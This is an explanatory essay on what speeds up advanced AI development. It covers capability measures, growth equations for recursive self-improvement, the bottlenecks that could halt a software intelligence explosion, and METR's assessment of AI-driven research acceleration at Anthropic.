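# What Speeds Up Advanced AI Development, and Why Speed Makes Outcomes Harder to Predict and Manage

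## Background: how AI progress is made, measured and sped up

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) refers to large machine-learning systems that write software, answer scientific questions and work through long computer tasks with little supervision. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable systems and currently replace them with stronger ones within months. An *accelerant* is any process that shortens the time it takes to develop a more capable AI system, or the time between that system's development and its effects.

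The time until a consequence of AI occurs therefore has two parts. The *development interval* runs from today until somebody builds a system capable of producing the consequence. The *impact interval* runs from then until the consequence occurs. Suppose a system that can find serious flaws in most commercial software is three years away, and criminals would need another two years to get hold of it and learn to use it. The first wave of attacks would then be five years away. Cheaper chips might shorten the development interval to two years. Theft of the finished system might shorten the impact interval to a few weeks, without any advance in AI. Defenders would lose time in either case, but a government that tracks only research progress would get no warning of the theft.

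### The inputs to progress

Developers make a modern AI model by training it. A program adjusts the model's parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers, until the outputs fit a large body of examples or score well on practice tasks. Progress in training depends on four inputs.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to run experiments before training, to train models, and to operate the finished product. It is the easiest input to count. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used in AI training doubled about every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or more than elevenfold a year. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute into capability. If a developer finds a training method that reaches the same result with half the calculations, it gains roughly as much as it would from doubling its chips. Data includes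 text, images, computer code, and practice problems whose answers a machine can check.

Research labour is the work of thinking up improvements, programming them, running experiments and interpreting the results. Until recently only people could do it. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents now write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. More labour does not remove the need for the other inputs. A laboratory with twice the researchers and the same chips may only have a longer queue of untested ideas.

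### Two measures of capability

None of these inputs shows how capable the resulting models are. Researchers measure that with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, but a benchmark stops being useful once models score close to the maximum. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020. The best model of that year, GPT-3, scored 43.9%, and GPT-4 later scored 86.4%. Since 2024, the leading models have scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the test has almost no room left to show improvement. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark stays useful for one to three years, which is too short to follow a trend.

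A capability index gets around this by combining many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI's version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, applies the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and borrows its statistics from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope *a*. The expected score is

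1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model at 140 on the index should score about 25%, and a model at 150 about 72%. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the same ten points raise the expected score from 39% to 59%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can place two models on the same scale even if they never took the same test.

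Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. The index's main weakness is that it relies on benchmark results. Developers can tune a model to do well on well-known benchmarks, and the index will then overstate what the model can do elsewhere. Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models (models with published parameters, which anyone with enough hardware can run) do this more aggressively than others.

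The *time horizon* is the length, in human working time, of the tasks that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues, mostly at the independent evaluator METR, assembled 170 tasks, nearly all from software and machine-learning work, and timed skilled people on most of them. Picking out a script from four file names took 3 seconds, writing a program to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies took eight hours. They then gave the tasks to 13 models released between 2019 and 2025, fitted a curve of success against human time for each model, and took the time at which the curve crossed 50% as that model's time horizon.

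Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of around 50 minutes, so it had about an even chance of completing a job the size of the data conversion. The 50 minutes is how long such a job takes a person, not how long the model worked. Nobody could rely on the model for jobs of that length, since horizons at an 80% success rate were roughly five times shorter. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months across the whole period.

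The main weakness is that the tasks are tidier than real work. They come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models did worse on the "messier" ones, although the trend over time was similar for tidier and messier tasks. The measure also depends on whose time is used as the human baseline. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. By 2026 the test suite was also running out of hard tasks. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February of that year, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. As Lee notes, the longest tasks in the suite take people only about 30 hours, so there was little data to determine the upper limit.

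The two measures are loosely related. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that ratio held, a steady gain of ten points a year would mean two doublings a year, so a time horizon of one hour would become four hours after one year and sixteen after two. The same progress would appear as a straight line on a chart of the index and a steepening curve on a chart of the time horizon. A claim that AI is "accelerating" therefore means little unless the speaker says which measure they are using.

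### Exponential growth and faster

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period, so its doubling time stays constant. In faster-than-exponential growth, the factor rises, so the doubling time shrinks. The following made-up numbers start from 1 in each case.

| Year | Linear (add 1 each year) | Exponential (×2 each year) | Faster than exponential (×2, then ×3, ×4, ×5, ×6) |
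|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 |

The doubling time stays at twelve months in the exponential column but falls from twelve months to less than five in the right-hand column. A forecaster who knows the doubling time can easily extend an exponential curve, even though people often call any such curve "accelerating" because the yearly additions get bigger. Extending a curve is much harder when the doubling time itself changes.

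Faster-than-exponential growth is also hard to detect early. After one year the columns are identical. After two years the exponential and faster-than-exponential cases are at 4 and 6, and that gap is far smaller than METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6. Some data show signs of a shrinking doubling time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* (2026). The revision may reflect a real change of pace, a few unusually strong models, or both.

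### Reinforcing and balancing feedback

A growth rate can rise because of *reinforcing feedback*, in which the output of a process adds to its own inputs. In a savings account, for example, interest earns further interest. In *balancing feedback*, the output works against further change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating once the room is warm. AI development contains both. Better models do more of the research that leads to better models, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work than the last.

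Reinforcing feedback alone does not guarantee acceleration in the strict sense, which requires the doubling time to shrink. A savings account with a fixed interest rate grows exponentially, but its doubling time stays the same. For the doubling time to shrink, the interest rate would have to rise as the balance grows. Whether AI research behaves like that depends on whether reinforcing feedback is stronger than the feedback that slows progress, a comparison that growth equations can make exact. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from empirical evidence that reinforcing feedback could be stronger once AI has automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that experts have reached no consensus on whether progress is more likely to accelerate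 or level off, even if AI takes on more of the research.

Growth also depends on the *generation time*, the time one full turn of the loop takes. A loop that adds 10% per turn increases a quantity by 10% in a year if each turn takes a year, but more than triples it if each turn takes a month. Some accelerants involve no loop. A government that gives its laboratories a large stock of chips brings the next system forward once, with no further effect unless that system helps to pay for or design later ones.

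### Earlier accounts of what speeds AI up

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, described the central feedback loop. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

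Good's argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how quickly. Each new machine could take ten times as much work to design as the last, in which case the explosion would fizzle out. The argument also starts only once a machine has overtaken people at everything, whereas AI systems took over parts of AI research well before that point. The modern version of Good's idea is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, which in turn build better ones. AISI notes that the term often refers to full automation, without human intervention. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) regards the concept as still speculative.

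*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, 2012) considered a broader range of factors that might speed up or delay human-level AI. Its "accelerators" were more hardware, better algorithms, massive datasets, progress in psychology and neuroscience, faster science in general, economic incentives, and the advantage of being first. Its four "speed bumps" were an end to Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), the exhaustion of easy discoveries, societal collapse, and disinclination, meaning that people might choose not to build such systems or might actively prevent it. The list remains fairly sound. Hardware, algorithms and data are all inputs to progress in the sense described above, and the two incentives help explain why companies and states keep buying more of them. But the list covers only the development interval,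 and it does not weight the factors, so readers cannot tell from it whether the accelerators or the speed bumps should prevail.

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) lists "accelerants" as one of 14 dimensions along which AI futures could vary, and defines three possible conditions for it. In a *compute overhang*, a new algorithm or insight suddenly makes far better use of existing chips. *Innovation* means a new learning method or architecture, perhaps with help from neuroscience or quantum computing. *Embodiment/data* means radical gains from a simulated or physical body, or from a new kind or quality of training data.

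Kilian and colleagues asked AI researchers and risk specialists to rate the likelihood and impact of each condition, and received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact. On a scale from 0 to 1, innovation was rated the most likely of the three (0.71) but had the lowest impact on society and security (0.30). Compute overhang had the highest impact (0.71) and a likelihood of 0.56. These scores are average ratings rather than probabilities, and many respondents found the impact questions hard to answer. Still, the high impact score for compute overhang makes sense, because a jump that needs no new chips gives outsiders little to notice in advance.

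This definition is narrower than the one at the start because all three of its conditions are abrupt technical developments. Kilian and colleagues treat competition ("race dynamics") and the spread of AI ("diffusion") as separate dimensions, and they don't include investment as a dimension. Yet a race between companies can make a system arrive sooner, just as a new algorithm can, and wide diffusion can hasten its effects without any technical advance.

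### Four accelerants

The four accelerants are AI research automation, investment, competition and fast spread. AI research automation, in which AI systems do work that human researchers and engineers used to do, shortens the development interval. Investment mostly shortens the same interval, because revenue from AI pays for more compute. But the same chips can also run more copies of a finished model, so that its effects arrive sooner. Competition shortens both intervals, because a company or state that fears falling behind has reason to build sooner and to release sooner, with less testing.

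Fast spread mainly affects the impact interval. Spread can begin before the public knows that a model exists, because companies often use new models in their own research before release, as CSET points out. It continues as others catch up or copy. In tests of cybersecurity skills, AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as the leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

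## AI systems doing AI research: the feedback loop and its mathematics

Of the four accelerants, AI research automation has the most developed theory. The feedback loop begins when a company trains a model that can do part of its researchers' work. The company runs many copies of that model alongside its human staff, and together they look for better training methods, write code and run experiments. Their improvements go into the next model. If that model is more capable, it can take over more of the work. If it needs less compute to run, the same chips support more copies. Either way, the company starts the next round with a larger effective workforce.

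In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate how large that automated workforce could become. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or roughly one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that a system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems, and that no chips are used to serve paying customers.

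AI companies have not yet fully automated AI research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, no system at the company can yet design and develop its own successor without people, and such a system is not inevitable. For now, each better model speeds up only the part of the work that models do.

Software improvements go through this loop much faster than hardware improvements. A company can use a better model for research almost as soon as the model is finished, on every chip it already owns, while a better chip design has to wait for manufacturing and construction, which usually take years. Much of the theory therefore concerns a *software intelligence explosion*, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from better software alone, with no growth in compute. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) explains that this matters in practice because forecasters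 need to know whether to expect the past five years' rapid growth in capabilities to accelerate.

### The growth equation

Most models of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The symbols have the following meanings when the equation is applied to AI:

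- A is the quality of AI software, which most models measure as the amount of useful work that a system gets out of a fixed amount of compute.
- dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, in other words progress.
- L is research labour.
- δ (delta) is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) shows how much extra labour helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5 they are only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.
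- β (beta) shows how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ / A^β. If the workforce stays the same size, this rate falls as A rises. With β = 1, for example, every doubling of software quality halves the growth rate. Steady exponential growth therefore requires a growing workforce, which in Jones's account came from a growing population.

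Full automation lets the technology supply its own workforce. Suppose that an AI system can do everything a human researcher does, and that a developer devotes an amount of compute C to running copies of it. The research labour available is then L = C × A, since better software gets more work out of each chip. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

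and dividing by A again gives

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, A is the only quantity on the right-hand side that changes. When λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, so progress accelerates. When λ equals β, growth is exponential. When λ is less than β, the growth rate falls as software improves, and the feedback loop dies out.

Researchers usually express this condition through the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces the ratio to a 2020 study of research productivity by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Roughly, r is the number of times software quality doubles when research input doubles once. At r = 2, doubling the input quadruples the quality. At r = 1, each doubling of quality supplies just enough extra labour to double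 it again.

Ord uses r for the whole exponent 1+λ−β rather than the ratio λ/β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the ratio is 2 but Ord's r is 1.3. Both quantities equal 1 exactly when λ equals β, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but their values are not interchangeable. Published estimates of the returns to research effort are for the ratio.

### What the estimates of r can support

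If research labour and software quality have both grown at steady rates, Jones's equation implies that r is the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of labour. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r this way for three subfields of AI. They measured research input by the number of published papers, and output by existing estimates of how fast software in each subfield had improved.

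The central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Language models had the highest, at 1.89, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. Computer vision, the analysis of images, had an estimate of 1.26 and an interval of 0.73 to 2.09. For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, the interval was 0.38 to 2.71. The data for computer vision and reinforcement learning are therefore compatible with either a loop that accelerates or one that dies away.

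Counting papers is a crude way to measure research. The count of language-model papers, for instance, leaves out computer vision work that contributed much to "residual connections", a technique language models rely on. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried another measure, combining OpenAI's spending on compute with its staff numbers from late 2022 onwards. The combined input grew about 3.2-fold a year while software efficiency grew about threefold, which puts r at roughly 0.96. But this measure also leaves out research, because OpenAI draws on work done elsewhere. If that outside research grew more slowly than OpenAI's, the true r would be higher.

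Computer chess offers better data on output because chess programs have ratings that researchers can follow year by year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists a published chess estimate of 0.83 for r, with an interval of 0.53 to 1.12. Chess programs are very different from language models, but an estimate below 1 in a field with good output data gives some reason to doubt the higher estimates. All the language-model figures also come from years when compute was growing quickly. Chan and colleagues point out that some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on the extra chips, in which case r would be lower once compute stopped growing.

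Chan and colleagues nevertheless use the estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, an estimate of the current pace from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The second takes about 3.4 months and the third 2.6. By the end of the ninth, about 17 months after full automation, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

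This calculation leaves out limits on compute and data. It also starts from today's pace, so it ignores any immediate jump from adding millions of automated researchers. In addition, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, and Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They hope the ratio r is still about right even if λ and β are not, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. If both exponents were half as large, r would be unchanged and the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months.

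*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sensibly judges that this evidence is inconclusive, but that returns high enough for an explosion remain plausible and developers should prepare for them. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence.

### Four frictions

Diminishing returns, a shortage of compute for experiments, tasks that resist automation, and long training runs could stop the loop even if historical estimates of r are above 1.

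**Diminishing returns.** In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, steady progress has required ever more researchers as the easy discoveries ran out. Defenders of the explosion argument reply that the equation already accounts for this through β, and that an r above 1 means the growing workforce more than makes up for it. The algebra supports them, but economists built the equation for workforces growing by a few percent a year, and here it has to describe one that grows by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation also sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. Taken literally, it implies that enough researchers could finish years of work in five minutes, even though some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Even if r really is above 1, it cannot stay there forever, because software eventually approaches computational and physical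 limits, though nobody knows how far away they are.

Researchers need **compute for experiments**, and 20 million automated researchers sharing one company's chips could each run very few. How much this matters depends on whether good thinking can replace experiments, which economists describe with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce compute, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress, just as a restaurant with one oven gains little from a tenth cook.

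In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) added this elasticity to the growth equation. With σ above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that λ exceeds β. With σ below 1, extra labour eventually stops helping, and an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because if ideas did become easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

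Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Using raw compute, they estimated a σ of 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily. They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments close to the size of the leading models. Because those models kept growing, the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. With this measure, the estimate of σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

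The answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models, which the data cannot settle. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This in effect holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the result of −0.10 could be badly wrong for that reason. The other estimate has a problem too. Adding the size of the leading models to the analysis changed σ completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

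The explosion argument also looks weak in the intermediate case, where σ is exactly 1, because only labour's share of the research effort then counts towards the feedback. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at about two thirds, so they divide their estimates of r by three. Even the estimate of 1.89 for language models falls to 0.63. The calculation of a tenfold speed-up in 17 months doesn't include this correction.

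One of the two main replies is that researchers can often predict the behaviour of large models from small ones, and that automated researchers might get better at it. But some improvements show their value only at scale. Tadepalli cites a study that retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. Training efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depended on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, while changes that helped at any size contributed a factor of only about 2.6. Researchers running only small experiments could easily have missed most of that gain.

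The other reply is that a bottleneck can still allow a large speed-up. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a formula in which, with σ of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times. A reader objected in the comments that the ratio of labour to compute had varied enormously in the past without either becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson accepted this as evidence for a weaker bottleneck, but found it less persuasive if near-frontier experiments are the scarce input. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this directly by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing the innovations they produce. A test at the largest scale would need the compute of a leading developer.

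Training data is a related problem. By one estimate that Chan and colleagues cite, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can also learn from their own attempts, because software can check the answers. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an agent can make a change and measure the effect, but it is less suited to biology, where a check may require a slow laboratory experiment.

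**Tasks that resist automation.** Suppose AI does 90% of research work instantly, while people do the remaining 10% at their old speed, and every project needs both. Research then goes only ten times faster. A hundredfold speed-up would require people's share to fall to 1%. But that share could shrink. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which such bottlenecks make growth trail off, but AI can offset this by taking over new tasks quickly enough. Chan and colleagues cite a related result for a setting with feedback through both software and hardware. They add that researchers have no empirical data on which tasks will be hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow the rest.

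**Long training runs.** Training a leading model can take three months or more, and adding researchers does not shorten the wait. Developers can work around this by improving a model after its main training run, or by finding methods that need less training to reach the same capability. According to Whitfill and Wu, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, found changes that cut the training time of language models by 1%. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much long processes would slow the loop, or on how far these workarounds can go.

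The 17-month calculation shows why the length of training matters. Its ninth doubling takes only about two weeks. If each new generation of AI still needed a three-month training run, keeping that pace would require either about six doublings per generation, a 64-fold improvement, or getting most of the progress from changes that need no new run.

### Generation time and the vertical asymptote

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately started producing further gains. Under this assumption, when λ exceeds β in the automated version, A rises ever more steeply and reaches infinity at a definite date. Mathematicians call this a singularity or vertical asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite capability. The usual claim is that a curve of this shape could fit much of the rise before some limit takes over.

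Ord's paper, published in August 2026, shows that even the idealised curve depends on how long one trip round the loop takes, which the equation leaves out. Suppose A starts at 1 and its rate of growth equals A². If growth is continuous, A reaches infinity after one unit of time. If the gains instead arrive in steps, once per unit of time, and each step adds A² to A, the sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. This is much faster than exponential growth, yet A is only 2 when the continuous version becomes infinite, and it remains finite after any number of steps.

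If the generation time stays fixed, no improvement per step, however large, can produce a vertical asymptote, because only a finite number of steps fit into a finite period and each adds a finite amount. Ord proves that a vertical asymptote requires A to eventually pass every level and the generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet the second condition because they add up to 1, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit.

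The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an early example in 1985. Suppose AI systems do all the work of doubling computer speed and run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling takes two years, the systems then work twice as fast and need one year for the second. The third takes half a year.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Years since the start | Computer speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 | 2× |
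| 2nd | 1 year | 3 | 4× |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 | 8× |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 | 16× |
| 10th | 34 hours | 3.996 | 1,024× |
| 20th | 2 minutes | just under 4 | about 1 million× |

The sum 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … equals 4, so the model has a vertical asymptote at four years. Reaching it would eventually require designing, manufacturing and installing a new generation of chips in two minutes. If no doubling could take less than three months, the pace would settle at four a year from the fourth doubling onwards. Computers would then become 16 times faster every year, but this growth would be exponential, with no asymptote.

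Ord thinks AI research very likely has such a minimum too. Some loops take only seconds, as when an agent rewrites the program that gives it its tools and instructions. But these loops improve only a small part of the system, and the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Ord suggests that an explosion could begin with exponential growth at human speed, then become faster than exponential as automation shortens the loop. Once the loop could not get any shorter, growth would be exponential again, at a much higher rate, before finally leveling off.

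A shrinking *doubling time* therefore does not show that a vertical asymptote lies ahead. Doubling time can fall towards zero while generation time stays the same, because each generation brings a larger gain. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued, the curve would never become infinite at any date.

We can infer little about safety from this result. If automation made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would still take only one year.

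### When AI becomes more capable as well as cheaper

In the equation with L = C × A, better software means more automated researchers for the same compute, but not smarter ones. Ord calls this a model of a "labour explosion", and Ho and Whitfill observe that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably change little. The model implies that enough researchers can make up for any lack of ability. Tadepalli objects that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

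Tadepalli's October 2026 paper divides AI research into many tasks and distinguishes two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much work a unit of compute produces on those tasks. All the tasks are needed, and good performance on one only partly makes up for poor performance on another. In this model, a software intelligence explosion requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough, and extra speed in one cannot make up for slowness in the other.

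If only efficiency improves, AI needs very little compute for the tasks it can already do, but people still have to do the rest, which holds up research. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the company has the same number of chips, so it must spread the same amount of automated labour across more tasks.

Each kind of progress has its own returns to research effort:

r(efficiency) = λη/β  and  r(capability) = λμ/((1−σ)β)

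When A rises by 1%, η (eta) is the percentage by which efficiency rises, and μ (mu) is the percentage by which the human-only share of tasks shrinks. In this model, σ describes how easily one research task can replace another. When η = 1, the efficiency ratio is λ/β. Both ratios must exceed 1, so the outcome depends on the smaller one.

With unlimited compute and a human-only share of 10%, the maximum speedup in research depends heavily on σ. It is ten times if tasks cannot replace each other at all (σ = 0), as in the earlier example, and roughly 370 times at Tadepalli's central value of 0.61. No one has measured this σ for AI research, and the central value comes from a model of AI and the wider economy.

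Tadepalli estimated the efficiency ratio by comparing two growth rates. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, according to a weighted average of four studies, while research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these rates is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Half the weight in the average went to a study of how quickly the price of running open-weight models at a fixed test score had fallen, after allowing for better hardware. The other three studies measured training efficiency, which is not quite the right quantity. The lowest of the four efficiency growth rates was less than a tenth of the highest.

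Capability is harder to measure because no one has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributed 46% of that growth to software. The estimate also depends on how much research work consists of long tasks. The lengths of METR's test tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. These figures give a capability ratio of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

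The 60% figure comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, in a test suite that is tidier than real research. Including all tasks longer than one hour lowers it to about 30%, although the capability ratio would still be above 1 with the other central values unchanged.

Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the figure depends on the ranges, which were chosen to cover the published evidence. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the draws, a result Tadepalli considers more robust. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

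The model includes compute only for running automated researchers, so it leaves out the shortage of compute for experiments. It also assumes that people keep some share of the tasks at every stage, which makes it unsuitable for studying full automation, the case that the equation with L = C × A describes. An AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that one task, so the 49% does not include an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement.

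## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

The best evidence of how much AI is already speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of studying internal data at Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because its researchers were using AI. The result surprised many forecasters, and it is hard to check because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence.

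### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave them test scores for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, counts of code, staff surveys, and records of its spending on running AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

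The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly the company's scores rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). For illustration, if the time horizon doubles with every five index points, then at ten points a year it would grow fourfold in a year, and at 20 points a year it would grow 16-fold.

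The estimate depends on which models are included. Anthropic earlier reported 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it adds newer models that Anthropic has not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that these unreleased models undercut one possible reading of the public data, that capabilities jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and otherwise kept to their old pace. The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. When METR tried other methods of calculation, the results varied more widely than the interval, according to Thomas in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*.

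Overall, most of the METR staff on the project think that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This estimate would be too high if Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, or if the index, which concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, exaggerates progress on other work. It would be too low if the pace has since picked up again, and METR saw signs of this in some of the data.

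The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have set off the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase and would have raised the pace to about 1.7 by itself.

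Most of this help was assistance to human researchers. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though they described early signs that it soon might. METR also looked for limits that could stop the feedback loop and saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would hold up progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

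The figure of 1.9 measures change from the earlier period, when Anthropic's researchers were already using AI. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had been available since February 2025. AI's total effect on the pace of research, compared with using no AI, could therefore be larger than METR's comparison suggests.

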